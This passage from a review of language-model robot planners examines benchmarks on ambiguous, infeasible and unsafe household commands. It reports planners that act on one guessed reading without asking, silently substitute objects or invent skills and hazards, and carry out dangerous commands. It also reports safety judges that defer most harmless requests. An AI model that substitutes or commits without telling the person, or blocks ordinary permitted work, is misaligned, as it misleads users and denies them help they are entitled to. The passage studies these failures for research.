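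Contestable labels cause a different problem because the commands have no right answer. Suppose people are evenly divided on ten of the 100 commands. Two robots do equally well on the other 90, but one always asks about the disputed commands and the other always acts. If coin tosses decided the ten disputed labels, the robots' scores would typically differ by about three points. With 1,000 commands, 100 of them disputed, the typical difference would fall to about one point.

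A larger test doesn't correct a bias that all the annotators share. For example, if they prefer clarifying questions and this gives a robot that asks them a ten-point lead on 100 commands, the lead will be the same on 100,000. Annotators are more likely to share a bias when a small team writes the guidelines and then follows them.

Contestable labels affect matched pairs more than single commands, because a planner has to get both commands in a pair right. If each label independently has a one in ten chance of being contestable, 19 percent of pairs contain at least one contestable label (1 − 0.9²).

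Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better. On SaGC, CLARA's uncertainty score beat the best alternative by 0.003 in AUROC when both used InstructGPT, and a few changed labels could reverse that. CLARA had a much larger lead in sorting commands into the three classes, with 71 percent accuracy against 53 percent for the next best method that Park and colleagues tested. Even if 10 percent of the labels were contestable and all of them favoured CLARA, they would account for only 10 of those 18 points.

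Doubtful labels can also make a model look overconfident. Derner asked Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to classify each command ten times. With its reasoning step switched off, it answered "clear" all ten times for 199 of the household test commands, but 38 of those had a different label. He cautions that some of the 38 labels may be contestable, so not all of these answers are necessarily mistakes. For the factory arm and the delivery robot, where he had agreed with almost every label, the model answered "clear" all ten times for 42 commands, and all 42 were labelled clear. Those commands were also easier for the models in general, so it is uncertain whether the closer match came from better labels or easier commands.

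## Acting on one reading of an ambiguous command without asking

A planner that mistakes an ambiguous command for a clear one will normally act on it. If a person says "bring me the cup" in a kitchen with a white cup and a blue one, it may plan to fetch the white cup without asking which one the person meant or mentioning the other. Silent commitment means acting on one reading of an ambiguous command like this, without asking or saying that there was a choice. A robot that announces "I'll bring the white one" before it sets off has also chosen without asking, but the person can still correct it.

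### What counts as evidence

A wrong action shows that a planner committed to one reading without asking only if the command was ambiguous and the planner could have asked. Planners also fail on short, clear commands. In *VagueBench*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed unnecessary details from commands, for example shortening "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread", and kept only the shortened commands that human checkers unanimously judged unambiguous. Success still fell by 19.65 percent relative to the full commands, and the rate of empty plans, which don't commit to any reading, rose by 54 percent.

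A correct action can still be a silent commitment to one reading of the command. With two cups, a planner that always guesses will fetch the right one about half the time, and a test that checks only the result will count those guesses as successes. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of software agents that select items on websites, addresses this by having reviewers read the records of 78 successful runs up to the moment of choice. They noted whether a reply from the user had settled which item was meant, whether the agent's own observations had settled it (or every reading led to the same item), or whether at least two items were still possible. Only a run of the last kind can be a silent commitment. The same check would work on a robot's logs.

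### Three causes and their tests

A planner may act on one reading of an ambiguous command without asking because it has no way to ask, because it doesn't detect the other readings, or because it detects them and acts anyway.

A planner may act without asking because "ask" is not among its skills. A researcher can test this by adding that skill and changing nothing else. If the planner then asks which of the two cups the user meant, the missing skill was the problem.

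A researcher can test whether the model recognizes the alternatives by giving it the same scene and command but asking for a list of the objects the person might mean instead of a plan. If the scene has two cups and the model lists only the white one, it has missed the ambiguity. If it lists both but still fetches the white one when it plans, even though it has a way to ask, it seems to recognize the ambiguity but not act on it.

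Asking for a list hints that there may be more than one candidate, so this last result shows that the model can find the second cup when prompted, but not that it considered that cup while planning. A mention of both cups in the reasoning the model writes before its plan would be better evidence.

### Planners that could have asked

The most direct evidence comes from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six vision-language models (language models that also accept images) photographs of real scenes, each with commands that a robot should not simply carry out. To write the commands, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in 1,250 photographs, then applied fixed rules and templates to the lists. If a list contained two red bowls, a template could produce "pick up the red bowl".

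The models replied in ordinary sentences, so they could ask a question. GPT-5.4 Mini then classified each reply as either a plan to act or an abstention, which included both questions and refusals. Its labels matched human labels on 97.5 percent of a sample of 200 replies.

GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the 420 commands that matched several objects, and the six models abstained on an average of 2.6 percent of them. The table gives abstention rates for these commands and three other kinds.

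| Model | Several matching objects | "Move that over there" | "My favorite drink" | Object not present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4 | 23.7 | 30.6 | 59.4 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 60.3 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.4 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 47.7 |

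The models were far more likely to object when the requested object was missing, so they were not simply carrying out every command. The "favorite" commands also come from scenes with several objects of one kind, yet the models abstained on 25 percent of them. The word "favorite" indicates that the person has a preference, whereas a model asked for "the red bowl" has to notice the second bowl without a hint. This suggests that many of the failures come from not noticing that more than one object fits the command, although the two sets of commands differ in other ways.

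The models may not have silently committed to one reading on all of the other 97.4 percent of commands with several matching objects. Some of the matching objects may have been interchangeable, so the command was clear. The judge was also told to count a reply as acting if it mentioned a problem but still gave a plan, so some of the choices may not have been silent. And because a model listed the objects, some of the extra matches, such as a second bowl, may not exist.

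The models acted on 88 percent of commands like "Move that over there" without asking what was meant. This is harder to excuse, because they had no earlier conversation or pointing gesture to go on, and different guesses would move different things to different places.

Yeke and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 Mini sort GPT-5.4's failures to abstain, across all kinds of command, by what GPT-5.4 had done. In the largest group, 964 of about 5,300 replies, GPT-5.4 picked one plausible target without asking.

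Newer models may ask more often, but the evidence comes from agents that operate computers rather than robots. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), users most often left requirements unstated in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of those cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other model exceeded 5 percent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites similar findings for text-based systems. One earlier benchmark, ClarifyMT-Bench, found that ten language models consistently asked too few questions, and that the problem got worse as conversations went on.

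*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o asked more questions than it needed to. The study gave agents in a simulated home 116 skills and a separate action for asking a question. A typical command was to bring "the cup" when there were several, and a language model that knew the right cup answered the agent's questions with yes or no. With no training for the task and only the robot's camera to see with, GPT-4o asked 1.9 times the minimum number of questions but completed 25 percent of the tasks. With a full text description of the home and some worked examples, it asked 2.3 times the minimum and completed 96 percent. GPT-4o was evidently willing to ask, so its low score in the first setup seems to have come mainly from trouble finding the objects and using the answers.

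These are averages, so GPT-4o may have asked many questions in some tasks and none in others. Every command in the test was ambiguous, so the results can't show whether it could distinguish commands that required a question from those that didn't.

### Planners that could not ask

Two other studies report many misunderstood commands, but neither can show how often planners commit silently.

In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) replaced the names of objects with vaguer expressions. In one of their examples, a person talks about baking a potato and then tells the robot to put "a heated one" in the sink, and the planner chooses a plate instead. They tested several small models with different planning methods. One planner, which combined SayCan with an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, completed 46.9 percent of tasks when the conversation and command named the objects, and 22.1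 percent when the conversation named each object only once and the command didn't name it. The share of tasks in which it failed to identify the right object rose from 22.6 to 53.9 percent.

These planners had to choose each step from a list of skills that didn't include asking a question. Most of the commands weren't ambiguous either, since anyone who had followed the conversation would know that "a heated one" was the potato. The exception may be the hardest condition, in which Jiang and colleagues also deleted the sentence that named the object. Some of those commands probably had no single reasonable reading, and a good planner would have asked about them if it could.

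The study provides some evidence about whether models notice ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues found that a model that had chosen the wrong object while planning could often work out what the vague expression meant when they asked it directly. Having the LLaMA model rewrite the command in plain terms before planning reduced its failures to identify the object from 53.9 to 40.1 percent. A warning about vague expressions in the planning prompt reduced them only to about 50 percent. The researchers conclude that planning draws the model's attention away from understanding the command. The results fit that explanation, but the model still picked the wrong object in 40 percent of tasks after rewriting the command, so it has other problems too.

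Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, collected 484 commands and corrections that four of the researchers gave to a virtual household robot. With five similar examples in the prompt, gpt-5-mini produced exactly the right plan for 67 percent of them and Qwen3, a much smaller model, for 59 percent. The study offers no evidence that the rest were wrong readings carried out without a question.

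The prompt required a plan for every command, and asking the user a question was not among the eleven kinds of action allowed. The labels don't record which commands were ambiguous. Plans were also scored by exact match, so a plan counted as wrong if it left out a step or picked up a different potato. Many of the errors came when the person was correcting the robot in the middle of a task. After a failed step, gpt-5-mini was right only 42 percent of the time. Even when the researchers put the test command and its correct answer among ten examples in the prompt, gpt-5-mini matched the answer in only 88 percent of cases, and ambiguity can't explain the errors that remained.

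### Why a planner might not ask

One proposed explanation is that every example in the prompt shows the robot acting, as in SayCan, and the model continues that pattern instead of asking a question. Yeke and colleagues tested adding a few examples to the prompt, including one abstention for each kind of command. On 1,000 of their commands, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate rose from 15.4 to 76.0 percent, and Gemini Robotics ER's rose from 18.2 to 90.5 percent.

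The original prompt contained no examples, so this experiment shows that examples of abstaining encourage a model to abstain. To test whether examples of acting discourage it from abstaining, someone would still have to compare a prompt full of example plans with one that has no examples.

Another explanation is that the instructions or the output format require an action. The original prompt in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* told the models to respond with what they would do "to complete the task" and to be "action-oriented". When Yeke and colleagues added a policy that presented abstaining as a valid response, the rates rose to 88.3 and 90.8 percent. Also adding the examples made little difference. In PersonaCUABench, when the user wanted to review things first, agents asked a question in 78 percent of the action tasks, mostly to get confirmation, compared with only 16 percent when the user told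 them to act. Instructions evidently have a large effect on how much a model asks.

Every command in Yeke and colleagues' benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The higher rates could therefore reflect better recognition or just more caution, and they don't establish that the models had already noticed the ambiguities and needed only permission to mention them. The rates also combine eight kinds of command, and those with several matching objects make up only about 7 percent of the full benchmark.

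A planner can't ask about a command if its format rules out questions. A fair test of the effect would change only the format. *OntoPlan* (2026) compares a planner that can ask for clarification with two that the test's rules barred from asking. On ten infeasible commands, the first usually asked, while the other two mostly produced a wrong plan, an unworkable plan or no plan. The planners also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from being unable to ask.

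More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. On commands such as "move that over there", GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate fell from 17.7 percent with no reasoning to 5.1 percent at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons longer finds a way to carry out the command. On commands with several matching objects, the rate rose slightly but stayed below 2 percent.

The remaining explanation is overconfidence after preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer complete answers over clarifying questions, the model may learn to commit to an answer when it should ask. This is plausible, but none of these robot studies tests it. A proper test would give the same ambiguous commands to a model before and after preference training.

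Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, claim that vision-language models overestimate their understanding of vague commands. (Their system shares only its name with the one by Park and colleagues.) They gave Gemini 2.0 a picture of a scene and a command such as "serve the food", and it produced a picture of the result. Their system first asked the user what they wanted. Six people tried the systems on three scenes and rated from 1 to 5 how well the final picture matched their intention. Gemini averaged 1.40 and the new system 2.90. When Gemini drew the picture from the instructions produced by the new system's questions, it averaged 2.97, so the questions probably account for most of the improvement.

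That is evidence that clarification helps, though six people is a very small sample. It isn't evidence of overconfidence, because Bekris and colleagues didn't measure Gemini's confidence. In a separate comparison, they ran Gemini with a single prompt per picture, so it had no chance to ask a question. They did the work in early 2025, so it also provides little evidence about current models.

### Is the silent choice what the user wanted?

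A defender of these planners could reply that people leave out details they don't care about or expect the listener to work out. On this view, many choices that benchmarks count as failures serve the user well.

The questions that agents currently ask lend this some support. Of 609 questions in PersonaCUABench, only 24 percent concerned something the user had left out. Another 53 percent were about things the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with the user's requirements. Making such agents ask more would therefore produce many useless questions. Answers can also mislead. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed.

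But this reply applies only when the person doesn't mind which option the robot picks or the robot can predict their preference. It does little to justify guessing what "that" means or tidying a desk in whatever way the model selects. The six people in Bekris and colleagues' study rated their satisfaction with Gemini at an average of 1.30 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the system asked questions first and Gemini drew the picture. Yeke and colleagues didn't ask users which of the models' guesses they would have accepted, so their study doesn't show how many of those guesses served users well.

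Even when it is reasonable for the robot to choose one reading without asking, it can tell the user which one it chose. Stoyanchev and colleagues used a similar step while collecting their data. Their system displayed each plan and asked the user whether it was right before the robot moved. The users corrected 20 percent of the plans but also approved some that were wrong, although they were trained and had been told to look for mistakes.

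## Substituting or improvising when a command cannot be carried out

A planner that rarely objects to ambiguous commands may also write plans for infeasible ones. Suppose someone asks for coffee with oat milk, and the fridge contains only cow's milk. The robot may use the cow's milk without telling anyone. Planners respond to infeasible commands in several ways:

- They name an absent object. A person asks the robot to put the knives in the dishwasher, and the plan includes "open the dishwasher" although the home doesn't have one.
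- They swap in a similar object, such as cow's milk for oat milk.
- They do the feasible part. A robot that can't wash dishes gets the command to clear the plates and wash them, and it leaves them by the sink.
- They invent a skill. A robot that can only pick things up and put them down gets the command to vacuum the rug, and its plan includes "vacuum the rug".
- They report the problem, for example by telling the person that there is no dishwasher.

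A plan that names an absent object or an invented skill will often fail visibly, because the robot's software cannot find the object or run the skill. A plan that substitutes an available object or skill can run without any error, so the person may not find out until they use the result.

### Plans that use absent objects

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on household tasks from two simulators. The models received a task and a text list of the objects in the scene, and had to return a formal list of goals, such as the washing machine being on. In one condition, the researchers removed an object the task required from the scene list. In another, they replaced all the objects with ones from an unrelated scene, so a request to put soap in the washing machine might come with only a table and a plate. In both conditions, they counted an empty plan or a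 refusal as correct.

The table gives results for five of the larger models in VirtualHome, one of the simulators. "Named" is the percentage of missing objects that appeared in the model's answers. "No plan" is the percentage of empty plans and refusals among the answers that named no missing object.

| Model | Object deleted: named | Object deleted: no plan | Unrelated scene: named | Unrelated scene: no plan |
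|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 7.1 | 60.1 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 9.1 | 61.9 | 43.3 |
| Mistral Large | 54.6 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 5.7 | 40.1 | 66.4 |

A model can avoid naming absent objects and still plan when it shouldn't. When a needed object was missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a plan in 94 percent of the answers that named no missing object. Some of these plans may have been reasonable, since a robot can still load the clothes if only the soap is missing. In the unrelated scenes, the robot couldn't do even part of the task because nothing it needed was there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned a plan in 34 percent of the answers that named no missing object, and Mistral Large did so in 83 percent.

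These plans used whatever objects were available. In one example, the task was to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, and the model turned on the shower. In another, the task was to wax the dust off a vehicle, and the model's goals were a dust-free bed and door.

The models named fewer absent objects in BEHAVIOR, the other simulator. GPT-4o named 10 percent of the missing objects in unrelated BEHAVIOR scenes, compared with 61 percent in VirtualHome. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. BEHAVIOR's descriptions specify which object goes where, while a VirtualHome task such as writing an email requires the model to work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard. People's requests at home are probably more like the VirtualHome tasks.

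The reasoning that some models write before answering shows one way the mistake happens. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, but that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". It used the command as evidence of what was in the room. This inference can be sound when an object is only out of view, but people also give commands that involve objects they don't have.

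More reasoning doesn't reliably help with missing objects either. Gemini 2.5 Flash named 62 percent of the missing objects in unrelated scenes with its reasoning step on and 47 percent with it off. But in Yeke and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 12.7 percent of commands about absent objects with no reasoning and on 4.6 percent at the highest reasoning setting.

The answer format may also affect the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly in VirtualHome, but among the six main models Yeke and colleagues tested, it did best on commands about absent objects. Those models could object in an ordinary sentence, which is easier than objecting in a formal list of goals. Yeke and colleagues also used photographs and different commands, so the format may not fully explain the difference.

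Telling a model about its mistake helps only partly. Chakraborty and colleagues let three smaller models try again in the unrelated scenes. The share of missing objects named by Qwen 14B fell from 71 to 55 percent with a general message that the answer was inconsistent with the scene, and to 42 percent with a message listing the absent objects. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 8B were 66, 59 and 25 percent. Even with the list, these models often kept some of the absent objects in the plan.

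### How often planners substitute

Yeke and colleagues' analysis of GPT-5.4's failures shows roughly how common some of these responses are. In 430 of about 5,300 replies, the model invented a target, for instance by planning to hand over a red card that wasn't there. In another 287, it planned to search for an object and pick it up once found, which could be the right response if the object were only out of view. It substituted a similar-looking object, such as a toy apple for a real one, in only 90 replies, and in 92 it split a conflicting request and tried to satisfy each part separately. The counts are imprecise because GPT-5.4 Mini made up the categories as it sorted the replies, and several categories overlap.

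Substitution is probably more common in homes than these counts suggest. Yeke and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose absent objects that would be surprising in each scene. A robot asked for a rubber duck at a workbench may find nothing similar to bring, whereas a kitchen without oat milk often has another kind of milk. Derner's infeasible kitchen commands ask for a missing variant of something in view, so they are a better test of whether planners substitute.

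### Abilities the robot doesn't have

The six main models had more trouble noticing missing abilities than absent objects. Yeke and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the robot could see through a camera, move around and handle objects. Their benchmark includes 1,067 commands that need another ability, such as a sense of smell to judge whether an orange has gone bad. The six models abstained on an average of 18 percent of these, compared with 41 percent of commands about absent objects, and each of the six did worse on missing abilities. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 did better on missing abilities than on absent objects. The six main models abstained only 9 percent of the time on 50 physically impossible commands, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup.

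GPT-5.4 often invented a way to get the information. In 188 replies, it planned a physical test, such as squeezing an object to find out whether it felt soft. In another 103, it made up a sensing procedure, such as carrying an item to an odour sensor that didn't exist. Some of the squeezing plans could work, because a camera can show a sponge giving way under a gripper, but a robot that can't smell can't find out whether milk has gone off by handling it.

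Park and colleagues describe two failures of CLARA that help explain why a model accepts such commands. When CLARA's sampled plans differ too much, the system prompts the language model with the robot's type and available actions, along with a query about whether it can do the task. If the answer contains "yes", the system classes the command as ambiguous instead of infeasible.

In one failure, a cooking robot that could grab, heat and plate food was told to clean the kitchen after cooking a meal with bacon and banana. The command mentions cooking only to say when the cleaning should happen, but the model planned to plate the bacon, and the system classed the command as ambiguous rather than infeasible. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to treat an infeasible command as feasible when it contains terms from the robot's own job.

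In the other failure, the model gave the cleaning robot an "organize" action that was not on its list of actions. The model seems to have evaluated the command based on the robot's job title rather than that list.

The system classed both commands as ambiguous, so it would next ask the person for more information. No answer could give the robot the missing skill, and the question might make the person think the robot had it.

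### What a list of valid skills can prevent

Engineers can prevent a robot from attempting invented actions. SayCan scores only the skills on its list, so it can never choose an unlisted action such as "organize". For their real robot arm, Park and colleagues used software that converts the model's output into a permitted action. A program can also check every name in a plan against the lists of skills and objects, and reject the plan if any name is missing from them. This would catch a plan that uses a dishwasher when the scene description doesn't include one.

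None of these methods checks whether a permitted action does what the person asked. The cleaning robot first planned to clean the desk, and "organize" appeared only later, when the system checked whether the task was feasible. Cleaning was a valid action, so a filter would have allowed the plan, and the robot would have wiped a desk that the person wanted tidied. The plan to turn on the shower would pass the filter for the same reason.

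Converting the output into a permitted action can make matters worse by hiding a step the robot cannot carry out. A robot that cannot "organize the desk" will normally stop with an error when a plan includes that step, but it will carry on if the software replaces the step with the closest permitted action, "clean the desk".

To catch a substitution, a program has to compare the plan with the command and notice, for example, that the person asked for oat milk but the plan lists "milk". But people and models also use different words for the same thing. In another condition, Chakraborty and colleagues renamed objects in the scene, such as changing "washing machine" to "washer", without changing the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept using the original names for 37 percent of the renamed objects, and GPT-4o for 27 percent. A check that required identical words would reject many of these plans, even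 though the model may well have meant the right object, while one that accepted similar words might treat milk as oat milk. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the objects are for, so engineers would probably need a language model for the check too, and it would also make mistakes.

### When the learned behaviour falls short

Some robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and a command directly into movements, with no written plan to check. *LangForce* (2026) trained one of these models without showing it any commands. It succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a version trained with commands. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the picture.

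A robot trained this way may repeat its usual action on whatever object is in front of it, even when the command names something else. If it has always put the apple in the bowl, it may still put the apple there when someone asks for a pear. This is an inference from the results, because the success rates don't measure what the model would do with an impossible command.

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a vision-language-action model to handle commands that cannot be carried out. Their training data paired feasible commands with commands that referred to absent objects or conditions. Including feasible commands was sensible because a model trained only on impossible ones could learn to reject everything. The model is meant to detect the problem, respond in words and find a plausible alternative. It improved detection of impossible commands by 58.89 percent over the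 baselines and increased successful responses to them by 27.89 percent. These relative gains don't show how many impossible commands the robot still accepts.

A robot may also understand a feasible command but lack the skill to carry it out reliably. In SayCan's office-kitchen trials, the robot failed to complete many commands even though the planner had produced acceptable plans for them. A robot trained to grasp mugs may drop a wine glass even though "pick up the glass" is on its list of skills. Asking which glass the person meant would not help. The robot could warn them that it might drop the glass or ask them to pick it up themselves, and its developers could train it on more glasses.

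SayCan can substitute a different action for the one requested because it multiplies each skill's usefulness by its chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pick up the glass" has a usefulness of 0.7 and a success probability of 0.1, while "pick up the plastic cup" has 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.07 and 0.18, so the robot picks up the plastic cup. This might be sensible if there are children around, but the person asked for a glass, and SayCan has no way to tell them why they got a cup.

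### When a substitute helps

Refusing can be unhelpful too. Someone who has just spilled juice and asks for a sponge would probably rather get a cloth than be told there is no sponge. The cloth does the same job, and they can easily put it aside if they don't want it. Substituting cow's milk in someone's coffee is riskier, because they may be allergic to it and the robot can't take it out again.

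A benchmark that counts every improvisation as a failure will penalize some good ideas. Some of Yeke and colleagues' commands contain conflicting requirements, such as handing over a block without touching it. GPT-5.4 tried to get around restrictions of this kind in 137 replies, in one case by planning to push a cup with a cloth. If the person wanted to keep the cup clean, that may be what they had in mind. Derner's loss matrix has a similar limitation, since it assigns the same loss to carrying out an infeasible command whether or not the substitute is welcome.

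Announcing a substitution gives the person a chance to stop the robot. If someone asks for coffee with oat milk and the robot says "There's no oat milk, so I'm using cow's milk", they also learn that they need to buy more oat milk. If the robot says nothing, they may drink the coffee believing that it contains oat milk.

However, the announcement has to reach the person. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it, but there was no cat. The model wrote that it couldn't fulfil the goal and would pick up a pair of trousers instead, then put the trousers in its list of goals. If the robot's software read only that list, the robot would pick up the trousers without the person seeing the explanation.

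Yeke and colleagues' judge had to count "I would do X instead" as abstaining, but a plan with a caveat as acting. A reply that openly offers cow's milk as a substitute could fall under either rule, so we can't tell from the abstention rates how often the planners substituted openly.

The robot can just announce a substitute when it serves the same purpose and the person can easily reverse the choice, as with the cloth. When a substitute could affect someone's health, or the robot can't undo the action, it should offer the alternative and wait for an answer. Someone in another room may not hear an announcement before the robot has poured the milk.

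## Recognizing commands that are feasible but unsafe

A command can be clear and feasible but still unsafe. Suppose someone tells a robot to put a slice of bread in the toaster and then push in a fork while the toaster is on. The kitchen has one toaster and one fork, and the robot can pick up both. If the planner drafts the plan ten times, the ten plans will probably match, so a check for disagreement between samples won't flag the command. Neither will a check for missing objects or skills. To recognize the danger, the planner has to predict what would happen if the robot carried out the command.

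### Four kinds of unsafe command

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test command to put a fork in a toaster, which is openly hazardous because the words alone reveal the danger. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025), another set of household tasks, includes requests to wash a computer mouse in the sink and to clean a computer with dishwashing liquid. A robot should refuse commands like these.

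Other requests are ordinary, but something in the scene makes them hazardous. In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025), one command is to toast a sandwich still in its flammable wrapping, and another is to boil water when a live wire is lying beside the kettle. Refusing would be unhelpful, since the robot can take off the wrapping or unplug the wire first. It makes more sense to treat such a command as clear and expect the plan to deal with the hazard than to call the command unsafe, as Derner's definition might if read literally. Someone who asks for a toasted sandwich wants it unwrapped first. The robot should refuse only if it can't make the scene safe.

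One reading of an ambiguous request can be hazardous, as in AmbiK's safety type. Suppose someone wants leftovers heated in the microwave, and only one of the two plates on the counter is microwave-safe. A robot that can't tell which one is safe should ask, even if nine out of ten sampled plans use the safe plate.

The remaining kind of unsafe command comes from someone who isn't entitled to give it. If a visitor asks the robot to open the medicine cabinet, the words, the scene and the plan may be the same as when the owner asks. SafeAgentBench, VESTABENCH and EmbodyGuard (Son and colleagues' test set) don't tell the model who gave the command, so they don't test this case. Derner's tests include such commands, and his gate carried out none of the 142 unsafe commands in those tests.

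### How often planners refuse

The main SafeAgentBench results come from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, so they are now mostly of historical interest. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 write 300 openly hazardous commands and 300 safe counterparts, such as microwaving a potato instead of an egg. They then ran nine planner designs on both sets in a simulated home, prompting them for the actions that would accomplish the task without hinting at safety. Most of the designs refused none of the hazardous commands. ReAct, a design in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting, had the highest refusal rate, at 10 percent.

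A planner can also fail to carry out a hazardous command because it plans badly. According to a language-model judge, a design called MLDT wrote workable plans for 69 percent of the hazardous commands, while another, CoELA, did so for only 9 percent, although it never refused. To find out whether planners like CoELA were failing on purpose, Yin and colleagues compared success rates on safe and hazardous commands. If a hypothetical planner succeeded on 70 percent of the safe commands it accepted and 60 percent of the hazardous ones, they would attribute the 10-point gap to deliberate failure. This is reasonable only if the two sets are equally hard, and both do average about five steps per task. Refusals and deliberate failures together made up less than about a quarter of the hazardous commands for every design, so CoELA was probably a poor planner.

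The wording of a command also affected how often the planners refused it. Yin and colleagues wrote four versions of another 100 tasks, ranging from a concrete instruction, such as pouring wine on a lit candle, to a general one, such as creating a hazardous situation involving fire. ReAct refused 19 percent of the most concrete versions and 48 percent of the most general. The model seems to have reacted more to words like "hazardous" than to the effects of the actions. This is a serious weakness in a household robot, because people who give a dangerous command by mistake won't describe it as dangerous.

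Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the results on these commands only slightly. *SafeMind* (2025) reports a larger change for LLM-Planner, a design that had refused none of the 300 detailed commands with GPT-4 but refused 37 percent with GPT-4o. However, its refusals of the more abstract commands fell from 31 to 13 percent. A more cautious model should have refused more of both, so the two studies probably differed in something besides the model.

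Son and colleagues found much higher refusal rates when they asked models directly. They gave 13 models, including GPT-4o and o1, commands with descriptions of the scene, and each model had to accept or refuse each command. Twelve of them refused between 83 and 99 percent of 541 openly harmful commands, such as dropping a heavy vase on a glass table. The other, a very small Llama model, refused 63 percent.

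Newer models did far worse in VESTABENCH. Sadhu and colleagues tested planners based mainly on GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025. The last of ten safety rules in the prompt told the planners to answer "Avoid" if a command was harmful, but they avoided only one or two of the 30 harmful commands.

Part of the explanation may be that the models in VESTABENCH had to write a plan. Jiang and colleagues concluded that planning distracts a model from understanding vague commands, and it may also distract from recognizing harm. Another possible explanation is that Son and colleagues designed their harmful commands to be explicitly malicious, while many in VESTABENCH sound like mistakes, such as washing a cooking pot in the washing machine. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same model on the same commands with and without planning. Until they do, developers shouldn't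 assume that a model will refuse a command while planning just because it refuses when asked about it. This is a good reason to put the safety check in a separate gate.

A perfect refusal rate isn't always desirable, because some of the labels are debatable. VESTABENCH counts hiding a remote control in the microwave as harmful, but this does no damage unless somebody turns the microwave on.

### Noticing hazards in the scene

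EmbodyGuard also contains 402 ordinary commands that are hazardous because of something in the scene, such as toasting a sandwich that is wrapped. All 13 models accepted every one. Accepting was the correct answer, but a model could accept a command without noticing the hazard.

The plans were much less reassuring. The best model, o1, wrote a safe and workable plan for 45 percent of the ordinary commands, and GPT-4o did so for 42 percent. For 34 percent of the commands, o1's plan failed because it left out steps, which could include unplugging the live wire. Another 12 percent failed because of errors in the formal language the models had to use, so not every failure means the model overlooked a danger.

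Pointing out hazards to the planner helps. *HomeGuard* (2026) describes a vision-language model that finds risks in a scene and passes them to the planner as safety tips. For instance, it can mark a switched-on laptop as an area to avoid, so that the robot moves the laptop before pouring a drink. *HomeGuard* tests this model on IS-Bench, which has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 risks, according to *EMBGuard* (2026). With the tips, a small Qwen3 planner completed 46 percent of the tasks safely, compared with 30 percent without them. But it completed 74 percent of the tasks in total, so more than a third of its completions were unsafe.

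### Refusing harmless commands

Refusal rates mean little unless researchers also test harmless commands. In Son and colleagues' study, most models refused nearly all the harmful commands, and none refused a harmless one. However, the harmful commands were meant to state the harm openly, so a model could have told the two sets apart by their wording.

Pairs of commands that differ only in the dangerous detail, such as microwaving an egg or a potato, are a harder test. Yin and colleagues used such pairs to test a filter in which GPT-4 inspected each planned step and stopped the robot if the step seemed unsafe. The filter blocked some hazardous commands but also many safe ones.

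In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with single-prompt judges. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to authorize a command, reject it, or defer it until the user clarified it. Neither model authorized any of 100 unsafe commands, so testing only those commands would not have revealed the problem. But GPT-4o deferred 48 percent of 83 safe commands and Gemini deferred 80 percent, including routine ones like fetching a towel from a shelf.

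### SafeGate's rules

Obi and colleagues propose SafeGate, which uses a language model to find hazards but leaves the decision to fixed rules. The model receives the command, a scene description, a list of the robot's abilities and a profile of the person the robot is serving. It looks for hazards in the task itself, then in the surroundings, then in the person's profile. At each stage it checks for physical injury or damage, psychological harm, actions beyond the robot's safe limits, and dangerous after-effects, such as an object left where someone could trip over it.

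The model produces a list of hazards, with the severity of each and whether the robot could prevent it, and a list of unknowns, which are missing facts that might affect safety. A second step matches each hazard to a library of templates written by people. A template contains the conditions that would prevent that kind of harm. SafeGate then goes through these rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

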